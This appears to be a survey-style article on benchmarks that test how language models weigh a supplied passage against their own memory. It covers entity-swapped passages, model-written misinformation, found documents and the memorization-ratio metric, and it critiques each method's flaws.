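| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

In all three columns the evidence is one unsourced sentence. A model's earlier reply is not evidence for or against that sentence, so a model that responded only to evidence would have nearly the same rate in every column. Gemini's rate is nearly constant, but it is high enough that the model looks gullible. DeepSeek's rate falls by 43 points. Not all of that drop comes from DeepSeek giving its remembered answer instead, because a quarter of its replies in the two-turn version matched neither answer.

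The two-turn version also showed the effect of popularity more clearly. Claude followed the sentence on 95.3 percent of the most obscure third of the questions and 71.7 percent of the best-known third, compared with 100 and 98.7 percent with the sentence alone. Across the five models, each 2.7-fold increase in page views lowered the odds of following the sentence by 31 to 40 percent, though the effect was less robust for Gemini. The paper's discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate on well-known facts in this condition as 94.6 percent, but its results give 71.0 percent for well-known facts and 94.6 percent for obscure ones.

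The experiment can't quite establish that committing to an answer makes models defend it, because the third condition added both the model's earlier answer and the words "New source disagrees." Being told of a conflict might be enough to make a model more careful. Separating the causes would take two more conditions, one with the notice of conflict but no earlier answer and one with the earlier answer but no notice. A further control could put an answer the model didn't give in the model's turn, to test whether it defends whatever appears there or only what it believes.

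The near-total following in the first column also has an innocent explanation, which is that a sentence followed by a question looks like a reading exercise. *Task Matters* (Sun et al.) showed that the effect of a conflict depends on the task. Three of the models dropped to low rates when instructed to answer from memory, which supports this explanation for them. Claude's rate under that instruction was 11.8 percent for the obscure questions and zero for the best-known ones. DeepSeek, which moved most after an earlier answer, obeyed the instruction least.

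The closed-book question therefore belongs in a separate conversation. If a tester asks it and then shows the passage in the same chat, the model has already committed to an answer, and the test unintentionally includes the effect of that commitment. *Three Regimes* started a new conversation for each question except when it was testing commitment.

The two prompts should also be identical except for the passage. Luo and colleagues asked for only a letter in the closed-book round, but for a short justification before the letter in the conflict round. Writing a justification may help or hurt recall, so some answers could have changed because of the new format. Running the closed-book question in both formats would show how many answers change for that reason. Testing an irrelevant passage of the same length would separate the effect of extra text from the effect of the claim.

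### How the claim is worded

Du and colleagues held the false claim fixed and varied how a user expresses it. They took 3,462 facts from PopQA, paired each with a wrong answer, and put the wrong answer into 19 kinds of wording, which made 65,778 statements. Some wordings changed the grammatical form, others the source, the speaker's certainty or the tone. The researchers ran 18 open-weight models with 1 to 30 billion parameters and analyzed 16. They counted a model as following the statement only if it accepted the false answer and rejected the true one.

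Averaged across models, the wordings that ranked significantly above chance for persuasion were commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions, emotional appeals and the tone people use with small children. Questions, expressions of doubt such as "might be", reports of someone else's belief and counterfactuals ranked significantly below chance.

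Part of this pattern is sensible. A statement credited to a reference work deserves more weight than one credited to the speaker's brother, and "might be" deserves less than a plain assertion. But an angry tone, or one suited to a toddler, provides no evidence about the capital of France. Other wordings don't assert the claim at all. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether it is, "yes" may be a cooperative answer within the supposition. The counterfactual version means only that London would be the capital of France if Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, so a model that denies London is the capital has read the sentence correctly and had no false claim to resist.

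Larger Gemma and Llama models followed the false statements less often than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models mostly followed them less often than their base versions, but Qwen3-8B's rate was 18.1 points higher after instruction tuning. Every statement was false and the test kept only facts the model knew, so a lower rate always looks better. The results therefore can't show whether a model that ignores an appeal to authority would also ignore a true correction from the same authority.

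For a test of appropriate reliance, it is best to group the 19 wordings by whether they change the evidence. Tone doesn't, so any difference between the model's answers to a formal and a childish version of the same claim counts as error. The named source and the stated certainty should affect the answer, but the tester needs to know how reliable the source is to decide by how much.

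## Making conflicts by swapping names, dates and numbers

Search-based chatbots mostly read whole passages, not bare statements like "London is the capital of France". The easiest way to produce a passage that supports a false answer is entity substitution, in which a program replaces the answer in a real passage with another name, date or number. Longpre and colleagues described the standard procedure in 2021, and dataset builders still use versions of it.

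### The procedure and the choice of replacement

The starting point is a reading-comprehension dataset, in which each question comes with a passage that contains its answer.

1. A program tags each answer as a person, date, number, organization or location, and drops questions with any other kind of answer.
2. It links the answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find the answer's other names and its popularity.
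3. It picks a replacement according to a rule.
4. It replaces every mention of the old answer in the passage.
5. It lists the replacement as the new correct answer and leaves the question unchanged.

The researchers tried four rules for the third step and illustrated them with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage saying that Saint Peter guards the gates. They also graded 80 to 100 items per rule themselves for fluency and correctness. An item was fluent if the new answer fitted the passage grammatically. To grade correctness, a person read the question and the altered passage and highlighted the answer, and the researchers compared it with the listed answer.

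| Rule | Source of the replacement | Saint Peter becomes | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | – | – | 98% | 91% |
| Corpus | An answer of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | A Wikidata entity of the same type, within a chosen range of page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type in the dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |
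| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

A corpus swap creates the basic conflict, as in the Taiwan example. Human readers missed the listed answer in 18 percent of these items, so a model that scores below 100 percent may still be reading correctly. Because the samples are small, each of the two corpus percentages could be off by about eight points. The loss of fluency is therefore fairly certain, but the loss of correctness is less so.

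Popularity swaps test whether a model is more likely to accept a famous replacement than an obscure one. The T5 model that Longpre and colleagues trained accepted famous replacements more often, at least on questions like those in its training data.

Type swaps deliberately make a passage nonsensical to test whether a model detects the problem. When a name replaced a date or number, the same model kept the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on familiar questions. The researchers say there may be good reason for a model to discount such a passage, so keeping the original answer could be the better response.

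An alias swap replaces a name with another name for the same entity, so it creates no conflict and either name counts as correct. This makes it a control for the effects of editing. The model still gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15 percent of the time, but in a sample of these answers, 40 percent were forms of the original name that strict string matching had rejected.

### One item by hand

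*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) used a modern version of the procedure to make misleading passages. One question is which NFL coach has the most wins. The original passage says that Don Shula surpassed Halas, and its next sentence begins "Shula retired". The program tags "Don Shula" as a person and replaces the name with "Linda Warren", drawn from its pool of people. The edited passage says that Linda Warren surpassed Halas, but the next sentence still begins "Shula retired".

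The surname is a clue to the old answer. Setiawan's program had a step for removing shortened forms of the answer, but it missed this one. Such leftovers are common. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a test from NQ-Swap, a set of real search questions altered by entity substitution. Of the 688 items that passed their first filters, 151 still contained words from the old answer. They discovered this by reading through their test set, and had to replace 39 of the 150 questions taken from NQ-Swap.

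Leftover mentions of the original answer can change a result considerably. CUB, a benchmark of how models use context, replaces only the first mention of the answer in one of its datasets. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) split those items by whether the true answer still appeared later in the passage. It did in 37 to 57 percent of them, depending on the model tested. When steered only by an instruction, a Llama model followed the altered passage on 85 percent of the items with no leftover mention and 61 percent of the items with one. A test that pools the two groups will count some of that difference as failure to follow the passage, when the model may have found the true answer later in the same passage.

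The replacement can also make the sentence absurd. In another of Setiawan's items, about a conflict between Indonesia and the Dutch Empire, the program replaced the empire with Samuel Adams Brewery. In one of Longpre and colleagues' passages, the River Jordan became "the His Airness River", apparently because the program had linked "Jordan" to the basketball player Michael Jordan, whose nickname is His Airness.

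Setiawan checked 200 swaps by hand and rated 59 percent fluent, 28 percent borderline and 13 percent broken. Among organizations, 41 percent were broken, because companies, sports teams and political bodies all share one tag, so a swap can put a brewery at war with Indonesia. Some date changes also broke the story, such as by placing a conviction before the crime. The ratings were lenient, since a passage in which the baseball broadcaster Jaime Jarrín becomes President of India counted as fluent. Leaving out the broken items hardly changed the main result. The rate at which models answered a misleading question when they should have declined under the benchmark's rules went from 33.0 to 34.1 percent. But the models were small, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might be better at spotting broken passages.

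The program would fail in a third way if it drew "Donald Shula", another name for the same man. Setiawan's filter rejects a replacement if all the words of the shorter name appear in the longer one. This catches "Shula", but it would let "Simon Peter" replace "Saint Peter", who is the same person. *When Context Misleads* (2026), which reuses NQ-Swap, therefore also compares the meanings of the two answers and removes items where they match.

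Benchmark builders also differ on which answer is right. Longpre and colleagues would count "Linda Warren" as right. *When Context Misleads* records Shula as the "world answer" and Warren as the "context answer". Setiawan accepts only declining to answer, so even "Don Shula" counts as a failure.

Setiawan's label is hard to defend for some of the prompts. One prompt told the models to use only the context and to decline if it lacked enough information. The altered passage contains an answer, so a model that followed this instruction literally would give that answer and fail. The models also had little chance of detecting the swap, since without a passage they answered only 12 percent of these questions correctly.

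### ConFiQA

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended substitution to questions that need several facts. Its benchmark, ConFiQA, starts from Wikidata instead of existing passages. Wikidata stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Kyiv, continent, Europe). The researchers took entities from the most-visited Wikipedia pages, so that models would probably know the facts, and chose 41 relations by hand. This gave 30,295 triples, which they joined into chains of up to four facts.

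The benchmark creates conflicts by replacing the object of a triple with another entity of the same type. ChatGPT wrote a description of about 100 words for each subject, including the true fact, and a program then replaced the true object, its aliases and its grammatical forms throughout. The order matters because a model asked to write the false version directly might ignore or correct the falsehood. ChatGPT also wrote the questions, which name only the first entity in a chain and ask for the last. The benchmark has three sets of 6,000 questions.

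| Set | False facts | Example | Listed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (QA) | The only fact | Kyiv is in South America. On which continent is Kyiv? | South America |
| Multi-hop reasoning (MR) | One fact in a chain of two to four | The film *Gully Boy* is from the United States, not India. What is the currency of its country of origin? | US dollar |
| Multi-conflicts (MC) | Every fact in the chain | Bobby Moore is a US citizen, and the US head of state is Željko Komšić. Who is head of state in Moore's country? | Željko Komšić |

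In the multi-hop set, the facts that follow the replaced entity in the chain are true. A model that accepts that *Gully Boy* is American can therefore recall that the country's currency is the dollar. In the multi-conflicts set, a model has to accept a false fact at every step.

Several of the paper's examples are incoherent, although it says that its replacement rules keep the passages coherent. The altered text about *Gully Boy* contains the phrase "Set United States of America the streets of Mumbai", perhaps because the program mistook the word "in" for India's country code. Another passage credits the score of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* to Dan Romer and then praises "Williams' music". A third says that Paul Allen co-founded "United Nations Corporation".

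Some of the labels are questionable too. One passage calls Angela Merkel "the current UNICEF Goodwill Ambassador (CDU)" and, in the next sentence, the leader of her party, the CDU. The question asks what position she held in the party. A Mistral model answered that she was its leader. The paper presents this as a stubborn response, although the passage supports it. Another passage says that the video game *God of War Ragnarök* was developed by Sony Santa Monica Studio and is "set in the United Kingdom". The listed country of origin is the United Kingdom, but a Llama model said the United States because the studio is in California. The paper calls that stubborn as well.

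These two are among only eight items in the paper's case studies, which are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for all 18,000. But they do suggest that some answers ConFiQA scores as stubborn may come from reading the passage correctly. Anyone using the benchmark should read a random sample of the items a model fails before drawing conclusions about the model.

ConFiQA remains in use. *OCC-RAG* (2026) evaluates newer models on all three sets, and *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) adds versions of the passages with the key information removed or blurred. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) put 1,000 multi-hop items into one shared database and found that false facts in different items contradicted one another, so at most 356 items could be used together. The items still work individually, but the full set does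 not form a consistent fictional world for a model to search.

### What swapping makes cheap

Substitution is very fast. For *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) produced 99,094 altered items in about five and a half hours on one computer without a graphics processor. An AI agent did the research and wrote the paper under human supervision. Their program discarded 43 percent of its starting questions, mostly because the answer was not a named entity, so questions about reasons or descriptions are largely missing. All 200 items in an audit passed four automatic checks, but these confirm only that the replacement took place, not that the result makes sense. One printed example has the actor David Soul born in "Amritsar, Illinois". The program also leaves pronouns unchanged, so "she" may now refer to a man.

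The labels are exact because the benchmark's builder knows both answers and can search for them in the model's reply. Some of this accuracy is lost when a second language model does the marking. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a swapped answer as the reference and a candidate answer that matched it. On one set of real search questions, Llama judged the candidate correctly 94 percent of the time when the replacement was plausible, but only 45 percent when it was random.

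The greatest strength of this method is that two passages can be identical except for one fact. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes two copies of a document and gives each a different invented value for the same fact. A model cannot have memorised either value, so if its answers change to match each copy, they must come from the document. *MemoReason* (2026) varies the share of entities that it replaces, using rules that keep each document consistent. Models reasoned worse as the share rose from zero towards half, then partly recovered as the document became wholly fictional. Documents that attach unfamiliar facts to familiar names seem to be harder for models than documents in which everything is new.

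Swapped passages are also useful in training. When Longpre and colleagues added them to their model's training data, its accuracy on unaltered questions whose answers it had not seen in training rose from 32.9 to 40.0 percent. The model had apparently learned to take its answers from the passage.

### What swapping leaves fixed

A test of appropriate reliance needs passages that deserve different amounts of trust, and substitution does not provide them. The altered passage keeps the style and apparent source of the original, usually Wikipedia or a news report. It gives no reason for the new answer, and the rest of its text was written about the old one. A model may also be right to reject a random replacement because it is so improbable, especially if the model recognizes the substituted name.

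Benchmark builders can vary how much they change a value and how many passages they change. ClashEval changes numbers by graded amounts, so some false values are more believable than others. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave a model several passages per question and made the swap in some or all of them. On one set of questions, the model answered with the substitute 10 percent of the time when a quarter of the passages contained it, 49 percent when three quarters did, and 68 percent when all of them did. This method varies how many passages agree but not whether they are independent, so it doesn't show how strongly their agreement should count as evidence.

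Another response is to use real documents and look for questions on which the model's memory is wrong. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) did this in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, with questions such as which disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, where the model answers malaria but the passage gives cholera. Their main models kept the wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases, far below the worst figures from 2021. The 2021 models were different, and a wrong belief is probably weaker than a right one, so realism may not explain the whole gap. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, built a similar dataset, CoFaithfulQA, in which the evidence is accurate and the model's most frequent answer contradicts it. Real documents avoid the brewery problem, but the passage is always right in these tests, so a model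 that always follows the passage will do well.

The text around a swapped fact can affect a model's answer as much as the fact itself. *Memory vs. Context?* tested 31 open-weight models with one-sentence conflicts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the question. Every model was more likely to give the false answer when the sentence was replaced with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same false claim. The median rise was 19 percentage points, and the largest was 57.

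## Writing counterfactual passages and synthetic misinformation

When a benchmark builder swaps a name in a passage, the rest of the text still describes the original person. For example, the passage may describe Linda Warren's record and then Don Shula's retirement. To make the whole text support the false answer, the builder can have a language model write a new passage, producing synthetic misinformation, which is false text written to be believable. The builder knows which words changed in a swapped passage, but a newly written one may also contain unplanned arguments, details and sources, any of which can affect the tested model's answer.

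### From the model's answer to a finished passage

Xie and colleagues set the pattern for this method in 2023. They used PopQA and StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Elicit the model's closed-book answer.
2. Choose a rival answer of the same type.
3. Have a language model write a passage in support of the rival.
4. Check that the passage entails the rival, meaning that anyone who accepted the passage would have to accept that answer.
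5. Have people review a sample.

The second step determines whether the passage will be true. If a model answered a PopQA question incorrectly, the researchers used the correct answer as the rival, and otherwise they used a false answer of the same kind, such as another capital city. For StrategyQA, they reversed the model's answer. Their collection therefore contains both true and false passages, which is why the passage about Otto Preminger could correct the model.

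When asked for the capital of the Kingdom of France, the model answered Paris. The rival answer was Néma, a town in Mauritania. ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph supporting Néma that mentioned a royal palace, museums and a listing on the French government's official website. A model that accepts this passage may be responding to the claim itself, the supporting details or the apparent government endorsement.

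In the fourth step, the researchers used an entailment classifier, which was right on 99 percent of 200 examples they checked by hand. It rejected the rival passages for 17 percent of the GPT-4 items that had passed the earlier filters, and for half of the Vicuna-33B items. Without this check, a model that kept its answer because the passage didn't support the rival answer would have counted as stubborn.

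Reviewing failures can reveal more than reviewing a random sample. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model kept its own answer after seeing only a passage that supported a different one. They attributed 34 of these cases to an ambiguous passage, a clash with common sense or a question that hinted at its own answer.

### Why one passage persuaded models and mixed evidence did not

Xie and colleagues compared their written passages with swapped ones. Given a swapped sentence that called London the capital of the USA and placed the Washington Monument there, ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. Models often kept their answers when given such text, but usually switched when given a coherent passage written for the rival answer. The researchers concluded that earlier models had seemed to resist conflicting passages partly because those passages were incoherent.

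They then showed models passages supporting both sides. The figures below are memorization ratios on PopQA, the share of answers matching the model's memory among those that matched either source.

| Passages for memory : for the rival | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 : 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 : 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
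| 2 : 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |
| 2 : 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

Xie and colleagues described the return to the remembered answer as confirmation bias, but much of it could be correct updating. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90 percent and a rival answer 10 percent, and each passage is 20 times more likely if the answer it supports is true than if the other answer is. The odds start at 9 to 1 for the model's answer. A single passage for the rival makes them 20 to 9 for the rival, and an equally strong passage for the model's answer restores the original odds. An unbiased reader would therefore follow a lone passage for the rival but keep its original answer when there was one passage for each.

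The effect of passage order is harder to justify. With one passage on each side, Llama2-7B's memorization ratio was 33.3 percent when the memory passage came first and 82.8 percent when the rival passage came first. The same change in order raised the ratio for Google's PaLM 2 from 38.6 to 72.2 percent, while GPT-4's ratio changed by less than two percentage points.

Differences between the added passages may explain the rise from one passage per side to two, which also looks like bias because equal additions should cancel out. To reach four passages, the researchers added human-written Wikipedia text that supported the true answer and balanced it with more ChatGPT text. Models may have found the Wikipedia text more convincing, and it would usually have deserved more weight.

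These results describe models from 2023. Newer models follow claims with less support, since those in *Three Regimes* followed a single bare sentence 85 to 99 percent of the time. But this doesn't show that coherence no longer matters, because a bare sentence contains nothing that could contradict the claim.

### FaithEval and obedience to the text

FaithEval, the faithfulness benchmark by Ming and colleagues, also relies on passages written or edited by a model. Its items belong to three tasks.

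| Task | Items | What GPT-4o did to make the passage | Reply that counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | 2,400 | Removed the evidence for the answer | "Unknown" |
| Inconsistent | 1,500 | Edited a copy to support a different answer, which the builders joined to the original | "Conflict" |
| Counterfactual | 1,000 | Wrote several paragraphs in support of a wrong option in a school science question | The wrong option |

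The builders had GPT-4o write or edit each passage, then combined it with the question and task instructions. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the passage supported the intended answer, and only that answer. The second condition matters because a passage that mentions both answers gives the model a choice. Finally, three crowd workers voted on each unanswerable or inconsistent item.

The counterfactual items got a weaker final check. They passed if every word of the intended answer appeared somewhere in the passage. The builders adopted this shortcut after a pilot study with people. Only 68.9 percent of the passages contained the exact answer phrase, but the main result also held for that subset.

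A passage can share words with the intended answer without entailing it. One question asks which statement best explains why a tree branch floats, and the intended answer is that wood is magnetic. The passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and Scandinavian shipbuilders who used magnetized timber, but its only comment on flotation is that magnetism "adds an extra layer of intrigue". A model that picks "wood is buoyant" has gone beyond the text, but the text hardly gives magnetism as the reason. The dataset's creators had also asked GPT-4o to make the answer hard to spot, so some errors on these items may come from poor reading comprehension. People scored 95 percent on a sample, which suggests that most items are clearer than this one.

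Ming and colleagues tested 18 models released by September 2024. GPT-4o answered 96.3 percent of the science questions correctly without a passage, but when given a passage with a false answer, it repeated that answer only 47.5 percent of the time. The prompt told models to use only the passage, so this was a failure under the instruction standard. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on implausible passages, which suggests the problem persisted in 2026.

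The ranking changed sharply when false passages were added. GPT-4o fell from first to 17th and GPT-4 Turbo from second to 18th, while Mistral-7B, which had the least science knowledge of the 18 models, rose to third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in both rankings, so a model can have the correct facts and still follow the instruction. Still, the ranking with false passages is a poor guide for choosing a model to answer children's science questions from web pages.

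On the unanswerable items, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replied "unknown" 62 percent of the time. Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model, scored 7 percent by exact matching and 25 percent under a looser rule that accepted any reply containing the word "not". For the strongest models, the choice of rule changed the score by less than a point.

When the prompt told them to answer "conflict" if they found one, Claude and GPT-4o both did so in over 93 percent of the inconsistent items. Adding the same instruction to ordinary passages with a single answer lowered Claude's accuracy from 90 to 85 percent and GPT-4o's from 85 to 83 percent. This drop in accuracy would not have shown up in a test that contained only conflicting passages.

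### False theories with signs of weakness

A false passage from FaithEval reads like a textbook, so almost the only clue that it is false is its conflict with the model's existing knowledge. *When Context Misleads: In-Context Learning with Jurisdiction in Large Language Models* presents FakeContext-Bench (September 2026), whose passages also contain clues in their wording. The benchmark has 700 families of false theories, each with five items, in seven subjects ranging from physics to history. The builders adapted 200 of the theories from real pseudoscience on the internet and invented the other 500 in the same manner.

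In one item, a user presents a private theory of mechanics in which the net force on an object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by the time taken. Three worked examples apply the formula. The user then describes a real 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 meters per second in 3 seconds, and asks for its actual average net force. The theory gives 24 newtons. The benchmark's correct answer is 8 newtons, because standard physics uses the change in velocity instead of the final velocity.

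The prompt doesn't label the theory as false, so the model has to infer this from phrases such as "I have developed my own mechanics" and from the lack of any support beyond the user's own checking. This comes closer to judging evidence than most conflict tests do, because a careful reader could find reasons for doubt in the prompt itself.

Among replies that match either the real-world answer or the theory's answer, the main score is the percentage that match the real-world answer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1 percent, Kimi K3 44.8 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6 percent. Three other models scored between 37 and 43 percent.

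These figures may overstate how readily the models accept false claims. In the mechanics item, the user defines the "motion force" of an object as its "actual average net force". The question then asks for the "actual average net force", so a model that answers 24 may be using the phrase as the user defined it. Asking what a force sensor would read would remove the ambiguity.

An experiment with Qwen3 base models, which had no training as assistants, suggests another cause, which is that the models continue the pattern in the worked examples. Base models learn mainly to continue text. Removing the examples raised the score by about 30 points on average, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by about 8. The examples are no evidence for the theory, because its inventor calculated them from the formula. With both the examples and the statement removed, the score was still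 only about 70 percent, so some of the wrong answers had nothing to do with persuasion.

The real-world answer is correct for every item in the main set, so a model that knows the standard answers and dismisses every unusual rule would get full marks. In a further version, the researchers stated in the prompt that the unusual rule applied to the question, which made the rule's answer correct. They made two copies of each item, describing the rule as private in one and official in the other. A Qwen3-8B model that they had trained to judge when a rule applies gave the same answer to both copies in 96.8 percent of cases, so it had not simply learned to reject anything called private.

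Training can also have the opposite effect. Symbol Tuning, an older method that teaches models to pick up rules from examples, raised Qwen3-8B's score on ordinary tasks of that kind from 69.7 to 74.9 percent but cut its score on FakeContext-Bench from 27.5 to 9.8 percent.

### Passages that nobody wrote for a test

Benchmark builders can avoid inventing evidence by finding existing passages that contradict a model's answers. Huang and colleagues did this to build CoFaithfulQA, in which the contradicting passages are accurate. They asked the model each question from six existing datasets five times without a passage, and kept the questions for which it gave the same answer at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then compared that answer with the dataset's passage, and a question counted as a conflict only if both labeled it one. Human annotators agreed with the two models on 90.4 percent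 of 900 sampled items. The set contains about 8,200 conflicts, although the paper gives two different counts for one of the six datasets and this total uses the count that fits its other figures.

Llama-3-8B's memorization ratio was between 8 and 21 percent on the six parts of CoFaithfulQA, and between 59 and 75 percent on the three parts of ConFiQA, whose passages contain swapped facts. Depending on which benchmark was used, the model would look either fairly open to evidence or very resistant to it.

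The contrast has several possible causes. CoFaithfulQA's passages are coherent as well as true, and the beliefs they contradict are wrong and may be weakly held. The model stuck to a wrong answer more often when it had given that answer more consistently, and did so only 3 percent of the time for answers it had given once in five tries. ConFiQA's questions are also harder. On the part where every fact is false, about 82 percent of the answers matched neither source, so the ratio of 75 percent describes fewer than a fifth of them.

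Found passages can also conflict when the truth is unsettled. WikiContradict, a 2024 dataset by Hou and colleagues, takes its contradictions from editorial disputes on Wikipedia. Both sides come from the same kind of source, so neither has a better reputation. Because the contradictions are between passages, a tester who wants a conflict with a model's memory must first find out which side agrees with that memory. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) did this with WikiContradict and a second dataset of disputed questions in *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, the first version of *Task Matters*. Their filter required consistent answers, which left 6,217 usable items for Qwen2.5-7B but only 177 for OLMo2-7B.

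In *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built DRUID to find out what a search engine would typically return, which neither CoFaithfulQA nor WikiContradict shows. They searched Google and Bing for each of 1,329 claims from seven fact-checking sources. They split the pages into paragraphs and kept those that a ranking model placed highest, together with the fact-checker's own summary. This gave 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Two people labeled each pair for relevance and for whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim.

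Half of the evidence retrieved for DRUID took no clear position or was insufficient to settle the claim. Passages written for a test almost never have this problem, because the builder asks for supporting passages and discards any that don't support the claim. DRUID's evidence was also longer and more hedged than the passages in two artificial datasets, and it repeated the names in the claim less often. In one of those datasets, CounterFact, which fills in templates with false facts, 97 percent of the supporting evidence conflicted with the answers Llama 3.1 8B gave without it. Such conflicts were rare in DRUID.

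The artificial datasets also inflated scores on Hagström and colleagues' own measure of how much a model uses its evidence. They exaggerated models' tendency to move away from the position the evidence supported, which hardly occurred with real evidence. No single property of a passage, such as its length, predicted well how much a model would use it, but properties related to the source were more strongly linked to use.

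DRUID has drawbacks as a test of appropriate reliance. Fact-checking pages often state the verdict outright, so some items test little more than reading. The researchers could not check the website's reliability for 26 percent of the items because those websites were missing from the lists they used. And with found text, nobody has decided how strongly each passage should count. RedditQA collects naturally occurring false passages from Reddit posts, but a benchmark builder who needs evidence of known strength will usually have to write at least part of the passage.

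### Properties that can pass for strength of evidence

Suppose a benchmark builder wants to test whether a model gives strong evidence more weight than weak evidence. The builder writes one line of gossip naming Ridley Scott as the director of *The Dark Knight* for the weak version, and has GPT-4o write a 200-word encyclopedia entry giving the same answer for the strong version. If the model answers "Scott" 30 percent of the time after the gossip and 80 percent of the time after the entry, the increase could come from the strength of the evidence or from any of several other differences between the passages.

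One difference between the passages is length. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting the answer it remembered and another supporting a rival answer. When they cut the rival passage down to the bare answer, the share of rival answers fell from 56.7 to 18.8 percent. Cutting the other passage in the same way made almost no difference, perhaps because the model already knew the details. Extra detail can be evidence if it is hard to invent or easy to check. But GPT-4o can add a production history to a false claim as easily as to a true one, so in this test the added detail is weak evidence of who directed the film.

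Coherence is also weak evidence that a passage is true, because language models can write fluent falsehoods on request. A passage that contradicts itself still deserves less trust, since somebody may have altered it carelessly. The arrangement of facts can affect which passage a model follows. When Xie and colleagues split StrategyQA passages into separate facts, ChatGPT switched to the intact passage for the opposing answer in 38.2 percent of examples, although the split passages contained the same information as before.

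A claim's plausibility belongs in its prior odds, the odds that it is true before the model reads the passage. A sensible model will accept a passage that attributes the grooves on Phobos to gravity more readily than an equally well-sourced passage that attributes them to an alien dance party. A benchmark builder who ignores the prior odds will mistake this difference in acceptance for a difference in the strength of the passages.

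Of the properties on this list, only the source should normally change a model's confidence. The source becomes a hidden variable when the model writing the passages adds one, as ChatGPT did with the French government's website. If only some passages contain an invented authority, a model that responds sensibly to authorities will seem inconsistent. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) noted that studies of knowledge conflicts had not examined the source of retrieved information, and built a framework to test how it affects conflicts between passages.

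The style of the model that writes the passages is the easiest difference to overlook. Sun and colleagues warn that a tested model may do better on text from a similar model because the two share habits of language. In their own comparison of plausible and implausible passages, the plausible ones came from the source datasets and GPT-4o rewrote the implausible ones, so models may have been reacting partly to GPT-4o's style. Xie and colleagues had the tested model write the passage supporting its remembered answer and ChatGPT write the passage supporting a rival answer. A preference for familiar phrasing would therefore look like a preference for the remembered answer, except when ChatGPT was the model being tested. In a pilot study with 1,000 items, models accepted rival passages from ChatGPT and GPT-4 equally often, which is some reassurance about those two writers.

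A builder can deal with these differences by recording each property and varying one at a time.

| Property | What to record | A comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Word count and number of supporting details | The same passage with and without neutral padding |
| Coherence | Internal contradictions and leftover mentions of the old answer | The same passage with and without one planted contradiction |
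| Plausibility | The model's starting probability for the rival | The same source supporting a likely rival and an unlikely one |
| Source | Every person, institution or document named in the text | The same wording with different attributions |
| Style | The writing model, its prompt and the perplexity of the text | The same content in the words of two different models |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, and the builder should calculate it with the model being tested. Human ratings may not be a good substitute. Hagström and colleagues first asked people to label the properties of DRUID's passages, but the annotators disagreed so much that the researchers switched to automatic measures, such as readability formulas and lists of hedging words.

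## Counting which source won: memorization ratio and context faithfulness

After a conflict test, each answer matches the model's memory, the passage or neither. To compare models, testers usually reduce these three counts to one number. Longpre and colleagues used the memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that match the original answer, a proxy for what the model has memorized, and p_s is the share that match the substitute in the altered passage. The researchers wanted to know how often a model keeps the original answer when the passage changes, so they treated a lower ratio as better.

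### What the ratio leaves out

Answers that match neither source do not appear in the formula. Three invented models show how much this matters.

| Model | Memory | Passage | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.5 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 |
| C | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Models A and B get the same ratio, although four out of five of A's answers came from neither source.

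The same thing happens with real models. On the ConFiQA set in which every fact in a chain is false, Bi and colleagues report a memorization ratio of 94.8 percent for GPT-4o and 70.9 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4o gave the remembered answer less often, in 30.3 percent of its replies compared with Gemini's 52.3 percent. Its ratio is higher because it gave the passage's answer in only 1.6 percent of its replies. About 68 percent of its replies matched neither answer.

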